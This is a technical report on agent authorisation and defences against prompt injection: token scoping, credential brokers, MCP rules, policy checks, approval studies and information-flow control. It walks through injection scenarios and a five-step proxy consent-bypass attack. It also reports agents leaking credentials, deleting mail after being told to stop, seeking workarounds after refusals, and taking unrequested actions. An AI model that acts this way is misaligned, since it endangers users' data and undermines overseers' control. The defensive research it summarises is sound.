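Applications can use Campbell and colleagues' standard (RFC 8707) to request an audience limit, which stops one service from reusing a token at another. This limit would not have stopped the Salesloft Drift thefts, because the group used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, where they were valid.

A credential's fixed lifetime only roughly matches the length of an agent's task. If a lookup takes 20 seconds, a ten-minute token stays valid for more than nine minutes after the lookup ends. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

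The authorisation server can revoke a token early, but many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. A short lifetime is therefore useful even where the server revokes tokens promptly.

### Stolen refresh tokens and tokens tied to a key

Expiry also achieves little if the thief has the refresh token and can keep getting new access tokens. Rotation partly solves this: each time the application renews its access, the authorisation server issues a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief has copied the current token, either the thief or the application will eventually try to use it after the other has already done so. The server can detect this reuse and cut both off.

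Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires rotation for public clients, which are applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's computer. But rotation reveals a theft only if both the thief and the salesperson's assistant try to renew. If the salesperson has stopped using the assistant, the thief can keep renewing unnoticed.

A token can also be tied to a cryptographic key. Under the Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard, the application signs each request with its key and the service refuses the token without a valid signature, so someone who copies the token from a log can't use it. NIST says DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. It helps a connector company only if the company keeps the keys apart from the tokens, since a thief who takes both can sign requests.

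*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's key in hardware that won't release it, as a passkey does for a person. An attacker who controls the agent's software might still have the hardware sign requests, but couldn't steal the key for later use. Keeping the key in hardware doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent itself makes the attacker's call and signs it correctly. The proposal therefore adds limits that a person signs in advance and human approval for individual actions. The design is a proposed starting point for a standard, so there is no experience yet of how people would cope with the approvals.

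### Tokens for acting on someone's behalf

The sales assistant's shared database account also prevents the database from identifying which salesperson made a request. OAuth's token exchange standard addresses this by letting the assistant present the salesperson's token to the authorisation server and receive a new database token that can name both her and the assistant. The database can then return only her region's customers and log both names. If the assistant passes work to a second agent, that agent can exchange the token again for one with fewer permissions.

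The standard doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each step. Whether they do depends on the policy the company has set on its authorisation server. NIST describes a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, as an attempt to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that each one passes on less authority than it received. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents delegate without approval only if the delegation expires and the system records who granted what to whom.

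*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent an identity document that is valid for minutes and that software replaces automatically. It argues against treating agents like service accounts, the accounts many companies already have for software. Service accounts often have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. An agent adds two more problems, because it chooses its actions from inputs its developer never saw and can delegate to other agents. The paper cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that put machine identities at several dozen for every human one, far too many to renew by hand.

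With token exchange, the assistant's token carries the salesperson's own permissions, so the salesperson couldn't use the assistant to see another region's customers. A stranger who steers the assistant by email could still use those permissions.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent that can read its own credentials may reveal them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests of the open-source agent program OpenClaw for the identity company Okta. In one test, an agent whose only task was to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website put its entire credential store, including passwords and a GitHub token, into the email address field.

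That agent ran an uncensored model, built without the usual safeguards, but agents running Anthropic's models also disclosed secrets. In one test, the testers played an attacker who had taken over the chat account a user used to control the agent. The agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, eventually sent them a screenshot showing an OAuth token. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token on request, then warned that the token was now exposed and needed revoking.

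These were single tests, so they don't show how often agents disclose secrets. Some agents recognised risky requests and refused them. Okta also sells products for managing agents' access. But Kirk and Daly's main conclusion, that agents "can't expose secrets they were never given", doesn't depend on any failure rate.

A credential broker applies this idea. It stores the tokens and lets the agent use them without showing them to the model. *Back to the Future: Hacking & Securing Connection-based OAuth Architectures*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Black Hat security conference, explains how most such brokers work. The agent keeps a connection ID, which isn't secret, and the broker matches it to a token for one user, one agent and one service.

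The agent's software can then fetch the token and call the service itself, or the broker can attach the token and forward the call. Forwarding is safer because the agent's software never receives the token. Either way, the agent's developer needs an API key to use the broker, and that key can be more useful to a thief than any one token. Composio, for example, had to revoke its customers' API keys.

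A hijacked agent can still make any call the broker will forward. The broker prevents an attacker from stealing the token and using it after the agent has stopped, but the stranger's email to the sales assistant works as well as before.

A broker also protects only the credentials it holds. In another of Kirk and Daly's tests, an agent accepted a suggestion to copy session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website, from one browser to another. The attempt failed for technical reasons, but the cookies would have given the agent the user's full access to the site, regardless of the scopes on its own token. NIST warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person, and suggests confining the agent to a sandbox.

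Users can also defeat a broker by typing a password into the conversation. OpenClaw asked a tester to do this over Telegram. MCP lets an agent ask its user for more information, and NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning to developers against using this feature for anything sensitive.

### Flaws in the brokers' own authorisation

Under ordinary OAuth, the application that needs a token also gets and stores it. A broker splits these jobs, and the OAuth standards don't cover how the two halves should coordinate, so each broker has invented its own method. Luo and colleagues found 16 flaws of four kinds in these methods, all of which could let an attacker into a user's account at a connected service.

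| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repair | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | A victim completes a connection that the attacker started | Check that the same person starts and finishes | 5 |
| Open redirect | The broker sends the victim's login code to an address the attacker chose | Accept only exact, known addresses | 2 |
| Client ID confusion | A user's approval of one agent also counts for another | Register each agent separately with the service | 3 |
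| Cross-agent account takeover | The broker delivers one agent's login code to a server belonging to another | Give every agent and tool its own return address | 6 |

In session fixation, an attacker starts connecting a service to an agent and sends the approval link to someone else. If that person approves, the broker stores the victim's token under the attacker's connection. The broker can't easily catch this because users log in to the agent, not the broker. To check who approved the connection, the broker has to send the user's browser back to the agent.

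That repair can introduce the second flaw if the broker lets an attacker choose where the browser goes. It also fails for agents inside messaging apps, because a browser can open the app but has trouble returning the user to the right conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio avoids this problem by having the user copy a PIN into the chat.

Copilot Studio had a flaw of the fourth kind. One click on a link could let an attacker log in to another organisation's agent as the victim and use any data and tools available to the victim there. Microsoft fixed this and three other flaws in its products. By the time of the talk in August 2025, vendors had fixed eight of the 16 flaws and were working on a ninth. The other seven, all in products from smaller vendors, were still open.

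### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP version released on 28 July 2026 tightened the authorisation rules, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports. Authorisation is still optional, so the rules protect only remote servers whose operators choose to use them.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a client requesting a token to name the server it will use the token with. The server must check that every token it receives was meant for it, and reject the rest. If the authorisation server does not support audience limits, the token may not name any service. A compliant MCP server must reject such a token unless it can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it.

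An MCP server must also not pass a client's token on to another API. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If a server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can use it to relay stolen ones. The API's log may show the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Clients may also be able to use their tokens directly with the API, bypassing the server's rate limits and checks.

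The July version also deals with clients that use several authorisation servers. These clients identify themselves to each server with their own credentials. Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids them to use credentials from one server at another and requires them to register again if a service changes authorisation servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, some clients must now state whether they are web or native applications, so that the authorisation server can apply the right checks.

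The same version removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later tool calls. Injected text could therefore lead the model to disclose it. Under the guidance, servers must not treat possession of the identifier as proof of identity, and should link it to the user named in the token. An attacker who learned the identifier would then still need the user's token.

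When a client looks for an authorisation server, it follows addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server can supply an address inside the client's own network, such as one where some cloud providers hand out credentials. The guidance advises clients to refuse private addresses and to apply the same checks to redirects.

### How a proxy can skip the user's consent

Some MCP servers are proxies: they give many clients access to another company's API. That company's authorisation server may know the proxy as a single application, with one client ID, however many clients use it. *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this:

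1. A user connects a legitimate client through the proxy and approves the access on the other company's consent screen. A cookie in the user's browser now records that the user has approved the proxy.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new connection.
3. The user clicks the link. The other company's server recognises the proxy and finds the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
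4. The proxy finishes the connection and sends a login code to the attacker's client.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the API through the proxy as that user.

The user approved the proxy but not the attacker's client. The other company's server can't distinguish the two clients because both reach it under the same ID. The client ID confusion described by Luo and colleagues has the same cause.

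The fix has to be made in the proxy, because the proxy can tell its clients apart. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the other company. If a client isn't on the user's list, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the login code. The user in step 3 would then see a request from an unfamiliar client. The proxy must also refuse any address that differs from the one the client registered.

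The attack depends on clients being able to register themselves automatically. The July version discourages this but keeps it for older authorisation servers. Model Context Protocol warns that some proxies are still vulnerable.

Under the newer method, a client identifies itself with a document on its own website. This proves who controls the website, but not which program on the user's computer will receive the login code. A malicious local program can point to a well-known client's document, so that the consent page shows the user a trusted name. The guidance tells authorisation servers to show where the code will go and suggests an extra warning when the only destination is the user's own machine. Per-client consent still relies on the user to read those details.

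### Minimal scopes that grow

The MCP guidance recommends that clients start with a small set of low-risk scopes and request more as needed. If a client tries something its token doesn't cover, the server returns a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. The client then requests a token that includes them from the authorisation server, usually with the user's approval, and repeats the call. The specification calls this step-up authorisation.

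Two of its other rules work against small scopes. When a client first connects, the server should tell it which scopes it needs. If the server doesn't, the client should request every scope the server advertises. *Security Best Practices* justifies this because a general-purpose client knows too little about each service to choose scopes, and the user and the authorisation server can still decide what to allow.

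If a server's first reply doesn't say which scopes to request, a client that follows the rules requests every scope the server advertises. This is safe only if the server advertises few scopes. Under the specification, the advertised list is meant to cover only basic functions, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a developer makes that mistake, the client may request a token with every possible scope, and the guidance warns that an attacker could steal such a token.

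The second rule makes scopes accumulate. When a client steps up, it should request the new scopes along with all those it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. The rules for stepping up don't include a way to remove scopes later. If the sales assistant reads mail on Monday, sends mail on Tuesday and deletes a message on Wednesday, its token permits all three from Wednesday on, even if the salesperson never asks it to delete anything again.

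A developer can limit this by starting each task with a fresh, minimal token, but that means more approval requests. The guidance gives mixed advice on this tradeoff. It allows a server to ask for scopes that the client may need soon, yet lists bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts as a mistake. Its "recommended" option is a middle course in which the server asks for the scopes for the current operation, plus related ones that commonly go with it.

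A step-up request can be a useful warning if it is rare, but NIST cautions that an agent that asks too often trains its user to approve without reading. A salesperson who asked for a summary of her mail and sees a request for permission to delete it has reason to suspect that something has hijacked the assistant. If she sees ten permission requests a day, she may approve this one too. An agent that acts on its own behalf has no user to ask, so the authorisation server must decide alone.

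### What the agencies say about privilege

The five countries' guidance, which NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates to 1 May, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This is a stricter line than most companies take, and it would rule out an assistant that can export the customer database.

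In one scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and inherits all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs record these as the trusted agent's actions.

In a second scenario, a customer support agent checks its permissions when it starts, then relies on the stored answers. An attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using an approval that the system should have checked again. Short-lived tokens limit this problem because the agent needs a new decision whenever one expires, but a stored approval can still be wrong until then. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want a fresh check of identity and permission on every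 request.

The guidance also recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, and that an organisation keep a register of its agents and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one. The guidance also advises using agents for low-risk work, but the agencies presumably expect that some organisations won't follow that advice. They support their recommendations with scenarios and don't measure how much damage each recommendation prevents.

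Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions in their February 2026 concept paper. Besides the one about least privilege, they ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends to do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether its user is entitled to see the result. For example, a salesperson might be allowed to see each customer's orders and each colleague's client list, but not a ranking of her colleagues by revenue that the agent could compile from those records.

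The paper covers agents inside a company and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. In August, NIST acknowledged that services that deal with consumers' agents have the harder problem, because they have little or no control over how those agents identify themselves.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on these responses for its August post, which also refers readers to NISTIR 8587, a draft report on protecting tokens from theft and misuse that the concept paper had already listed among the guidelines NIST planned to apply. The laboratory project meant to show how to apply the standards to agents was still at the planning stage in November. NIST intends the project to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

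### Whether existing identity standards are enough

NIST's August post argues that companies should build on the standards they already have. Shared passwords, static keys and overly broad roles caused trouble long before agents did, and companies can already use remedies such as short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience. Several recent incidents support this. LiteLLM and PocketOS could both have avoided the damage without a new standard. LiteLLM failed to revoke a key it knew it had published, and PocketOS's agent found a long-lived token for the whole account.

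*InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a new protocol for agents, objects that OAuth assumes a human authorises the application. It argues that agents need credentials that also record what they can do, what code they run and who delegated to whom. The objection about human authorisation goes too far, since OAuth has long let applications get tokens with no user present. The point about delegation is stronger. Token exchange can record who is acting for whom, but *InterSAGE* notes that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, has catalogued gaps in how current standards handle agents.

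*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that large cloud companies, including Alibaba Cloud, now sell identity management for agents. It also describes a Cloud Security Alliance framework under which an agent's credential would include its purpose.

Stating a purpose in a token doesn't establish whether a call serves that purpose. If the sales assistant's token gave its purpose as "answer customers' questions", both the salesperson's reply to a client and the stranger's theft by email would look like answers to customers. OAuth also checks one request at a time, so it still misses a forbidden sequence of calls when each call is permitted on its own. A reader commenting on NIST's post similarly complains that an agent can drift away from what its user approved even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

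Narrower authorisations could close part of this gap. The authorisation server could issue the assistant one token to read a single client's record and another to send a single message to that client's address. The assistant then couldn't read the rest of the database or send anything to another address, even if it followed instructions in the stranger's email. But someone has to work out which record and which address the task requires. The salesperson won't want to specify them for every request, and if the model does it after reading the stranger's email, the attacker can influence the token request as easily as the API call.

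## Can a check outside the model block a forbidden call?

If a company writes its access rules into an agent's instructions, the model decides whether to follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A policy check gives the decision to software outside the model. Before a tool call reaches a service, the software allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide.

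### What a policy check can see

The check runs after the model requests a call and before the host attaches a credential. A developer can build it into the host application or into a proxy, a program that passes calls between the host and its MCP servers. The check can depend on the caller, the tool, the arguments and, if the host supplies it, the user's original task, which the mail service never receives.

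Injected text can change what the model requests, but not the rules or the code that applies them. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden calls still lets 1% through, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can search efficiently for inputs that produce these failures. A fixed comparison of two addresses gives the same result however the attacker words the email.

### One rule for the sales assistant

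Suppose the company adopts this rule: "While working on a client's request, the assistant may send email only to the address stored for that client." When the salesperson opens a client's conversation, the host looks up the address in the customer database without involving the model.

The salesperson asks the assistant to send the client a copy of her latest order. The model requests the mail-sending tool with the client's address as the recipient. The check finds that this address matches the stored one and lets the call through.

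Later, text in a stranger's email leads the model to request the same tool with an outside address. The addresses differ, so the check blocks the call and the host does not attach the token. The model gets an error message and can continue the salesperson's task.

The rule doesn't cover what the message contains. If the attacker is a client, the assistant could send another client's records to the attacker's own address, and the check would allow it. The rule also depends on the stored address being right. If clients can change their address through a web form, anyone who breaks into a client's account can redirect the mail the assistant sends that client.

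Agents also tend to look for a workaround after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. If the assistant can't email the data, it might send it through a share link or a web request instead. The company needs rules for those tools too, and the check should refuse any call that no rule covers.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

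The host can also leave a tool off the list it gives the model. This removes the whole tool, so the host can't use this method to allow emails to clients but block emails to strangers. The host refuses a call later, when it can inspect the arguments.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested hiding against written instructions. The 200 tasks pushed models towards tools outside their role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to pay an urgent refund. Other tasks asked for the forbidden action directly, implied it, or led up to it with a harmless request. Each model chose from between 71 and 182 tools, in three conditions:

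| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, with a list of permitted ones | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. Nobody had told the models in the 48–68% condition which tools were forbidden, although Uppala's abstract describes that range as disobedience to explicit instructions. The middle column is the fair test of instructions, which helped one model a great deal and another very little.

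The models also had to choose a tool every time. In a separate test that let them decline, Uppala gave each model 100 requests that its permitted tools could not fulfil. With the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call for 99% of them, compared with 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. The forced choice may therefore explain much of Claude Haiku 4.5's 11.5%.

The zeros in the last column were predictable from the proxy's design. Uppala's proxy removes forbidden tools from the model's list so the model can't choose them, then checks each call in case injected text names a hidden tool. But the experiment counted only calls to forbidden tools, so an agent that may pay refunds could pay every one to the wrong person and still score 0%. The sales assistant needs its mail and database tools, so the proxy would have to show them, and a stranger's email could still lead the assistant to misuse them.

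The proxy also trusts the tool registry and the signed token that states the agent's role, so it cannot stop an attacker who plants a malicious description in the registry or steals the signing key.

### Showing risky tools only when the task needs them

Iyer and Babu's software recalculates the list of tools available to the agent at every step, instead of keeping it fixed. It has a record of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is, and it looks for the chain of tools that completes the task with the lowest total score. Every tool adds 1 to the score, and a high-risk tool adds a further 4λ, where λ is a weight the company sets. The software therefore chooses a chain without high-risk tools over a chain with one if the safer chain has fewer than 4λ extra steps, or fewer than eight at the default of λ = 2. If the task needs a high-risk tool, the tool stays hidden until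 a trusted step authorises it.

Iyer and Babu ran 240 attacks on each of seven models. When the software chose the shortest chain of tools and ignored risk and authorisation, the attacks triggered a high-risk call 25% of the time. The rate was the same for every model because 20 of the benchmark's 80 tasks offered a risky shortcut. When the software applied the risk rules, the attacks never triggered a high-risk call. In a further test with a simulated agent that obeyed every injection it could, forged authorisations brought the rate back to 25%.

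The extra steps increased the models' use of text tokens by about 17%. When the weight λ was badly chosen, at 0.5, the software selected risky shortcuts that it then did not unlock, and it failed half the tasks that required authorisation.

### Progent's rules for arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks arguments as well as tool names. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. It could express the sales assistant's email rule directly, by allowing the mail tool when the recipient is the client's stored address.

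Rules for a task may have to change while the agent works. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the model may propose a rule that allows this too.

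Both proposals come from text in an email. Progent checks only whether the new rules permit anything the old ones didn't, not which proposal is legitimate. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). A solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* doesn't. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one fails the test and needs approval.

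Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, the simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that NIST also used:

| Handling of the rules | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Model writes rules once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Model updates rules, Progent accepts every expansion | 1.0% |
| Careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

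The main result of 1.0% comes from the version that accepted every expansion, so in that test the model-written rules blocked the attacks and the solver blocked nothing. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the same setup cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

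The solver is useful when someone refuses bad expansions. Only 6% of updates needed approval, few enough for a person to read. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never grant unrestricted access to a payment tool and would reject a malicious address. Their 0% result depends on that assumption and may not hold if the reviewer is a busy salesperson.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that an attacker's text in a tool result may lead the model to loosen Progent's rules. The paper's description of Progent leaves out the solver, which would detect that the rules had been loosened. The objection still applies if a company automatically approves changes that loosen the rules.

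### AC4A's rules for resources

Progent's rules apply to particular tools, so if the sales assistant can read a calendar through two different tools, the company has to write the same restriction twice. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. An application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, such as years, months and days in a calendar, and each permission pairs a part of that hierarchy with an action. For example, permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month.

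When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted all of them. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It then needed separate permission to book a particular flight and to read a credit card.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the checks with the flight booking and a game of noughts and crosses, but they report no attack success rates. The demonstrations show that the checks can work, but they don't measure how well the checks hold up against attackers. AC4A also relies on each application to report correctly what its calls do. If the calendar's function reports that a call reads January when it reads into February, the agent can see events that the user never meant to share.

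In AC4A, a permission lasts until someone removes it. If the user lets an agent change one meeting, the agent can later delete another meeting on the same day. AC4A also can't easily express a rule such as "pay only if the total is under $200", which Progent can.

### Changing a call instead of refusing it

A permitted call can contain more private data than the service needs. If someone asks an assistant about the weather near her cancer clinic, the assistant may send the clinic's name to the weather service, which needs only the city. Blocking the call would protect her privacy but leave her without a forecast.

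*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes software that rewrites a tool call's arguments before the call runs. The software looks for sensitive details and compares them with what the tool needs. It then removes the unnecessary ones, makes them less precise or replaces them with harmless values. In the paper's tests of three models on everyday tasks, 81–88% of calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail. Explicit privacy instructions lowered this to 36–76%.

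On 307 calls by live models, the rewriting cut the researchers' measure of unnecessary disclosure by 81.2–92.0%, depending on the model. The measure weights each unnecessary detail by its sensitivity and by how far the user can trust the service. But it includes only details that the software detected, and the basic version missed more than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. In a separate test, 16 of 20 whole tasks gave equivalent results after rewriting. The four failures were all map tasks in which the software had removed the address the user wanted to find.

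ToolMinimize could remove some private details from a hijacked call, but it is not designed to stop prompt injection and might not detect that the recipient is an attacker.

### Who writes the rules

A policy check enforces whatever rules it is given, including bad ones. The sales company's security staff know which data is confidential, but they can't foresee every request. The salesperson knows what she wants but may not know which calls her request requires. A model can write rules for each request, but it may misinterpret the task or, if it reads outside text first, write the rules an attacker wants.

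In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that account for individual users' permissions. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents often made users choose between frequent approval requests and review by another model, which gave them little insight or control. Attackers can also deceive a reviewing model by adapting to it.

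Yan tried to make rules easier to write by letting people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending money or deleting something. A model then decided which tools had each consequence. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Its labels for some ambiguous tools also changed between runs. Yan chose many difficult tools for the test, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. Even so, Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

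With Progent, a company's staff can write a few fixed rules that apply to every task, and a model can write narrower ones for each request. If the fixed rules forbid a call, the model's rules can't allow it. For example, the company could forbid all mail to addresses outside its customer database and let the model choose which customer's address a task requires. If the model made a mistake, mail could go to the wrong customer, but not to an address outside the database.

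### Agents that work through a browser

All these checks are easiest to apply when each tool has a clear name and purpose. An agent that controls a browser may have only tools for clicking and typing. The same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is on the screen, so a rule about clicks does little to control what the agent does. Progent doesn't cover such agents.

AC4A deals with this by covering parts of the page before the agent sees it. An agent with permission only to read a calendar can see the events but not the button that saves a new one. Someone has to record which part of the page belongs to which resource, and a redesign can make that record wrong. Any part missing from the record stays visible by default. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these records to be AC4A's biggest practical limitation.

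ceLLMate, another system that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, checks the requests the browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicked, a request to delete a message has to reach the mail service in a form that the service understands. The website's developers still have to supply information about what the requests mean.

### When a person has to decide

A check can hold a call until a person approves it. This lets a company handle cases that its rules don't cover, but only if reviewers can recognise a bad call and are still paying attention when one appears.

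In Yan's August 2026 experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants worked with one of three designs:

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
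|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model decides some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Follow rules the participant wrote in advance | 10.9 | 60.4% |

People who were asked to approve each action still allowed two in five of the unrequested ones. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them probably found helpful. Excluding that call lowers the figure to 32.4%. The unrequested actions came from the assistant rather than an attacker, and no real money or data was at stake.

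Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one. Even so, the result does not support the idea that users protect themselves better by writing their own rules.

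Over time, people also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 89% and let the other 116 through. Anthropic used the results to support making automated review the default, which also lets its agent work longer without interruption.

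Many approval prompts give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. People seem to take more care when they can see the whole job. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual prompts.

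One remedy is to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it. A sandbox helps less with the sales assistant, whose work is mostly sending messages and changing records in outside services.

Another option is to tie each approval to a specific effect, so that approving an email to one client can't authorise a different email. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs of this kind with simulated approvers. The agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But an attacker who could send unlimited approval requests always got one through. Limiting the number of requests reduced the attacker's success rate to 45–60% under the default policy, which is still too high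 to rely on approval alone.

The sales company could require the salesperson's approval only for emails to new recipients. The check would automatically allow email to the current client's stored address and refuse any message with a database export attached. If she sends 40 emails a day and two go to new addresses, she sees two prompts instead of 40. Each prompt should show the recipient and full message from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

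## Can a system stop private data from flowing from one API to another?

Even with the sales company's rule about stored addresses, a client who hijacks the assistant could have it send them another client's records. To refuse that message, the software needs a record of where the text came from. Information-flow tracking provides this by labeling data when a tool returns it, carrying the labels along as the agent works, and checking them before the data leaves the system.

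### How labels combine

Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give rules for combining them. If an agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both inputs may read the result:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

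The result of combining two inputs is trusted only if both inputs are. A strict policy lets a call send data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data and no untrusted text influenced the choice of call.

Suppose the salesperson asks the assistant to summarise a client's record for a colleague covering her holiday. The company allows the salesperson, the colleague and their manager to read the record.

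1. The software labels the salesperson's request as trusted.
2. The database returns the record, which the software labels as trusted and readable by those three people.
3. The model writes a summary, which inherits both labels.
4. The model asks the mail tool to send the summary to the colleague. The colleague is a reader and nothing untrusted influenced the call, so it passes.

If the model addressed the same summary to someone outside the company, the software would refuse the call because the recipient is not one of the three readers. If the company also listed each client as a reader of their own record, the assistant could send clients their own data but not each other's.

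Labels can catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may be read only by people allowed to read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

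It is hard to tell which inputs shaped a model's answer, so the software usually assumes that the model used everything it has read. One untrusted input therefore makes all later calls untrusted. If the assistant reads a client's email before it summarises the record, the strict policy stops it from sending the summary even to the colleague.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. Willison suggested this in 2023, and CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), puts it into practice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the steps:

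1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program that completes the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps each tool's result in a variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. If a step requires reading the data, such as summarising an email, the program passes the variable to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which data each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

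A stranger's email could make the colleague's summary wrong, but it couldn't add a call that sends the summary elsewhere. This property is called control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs, but every branch existed before the data arrived. The policies in step 4 are still necessary because injected text can change the data that a planned call sends.

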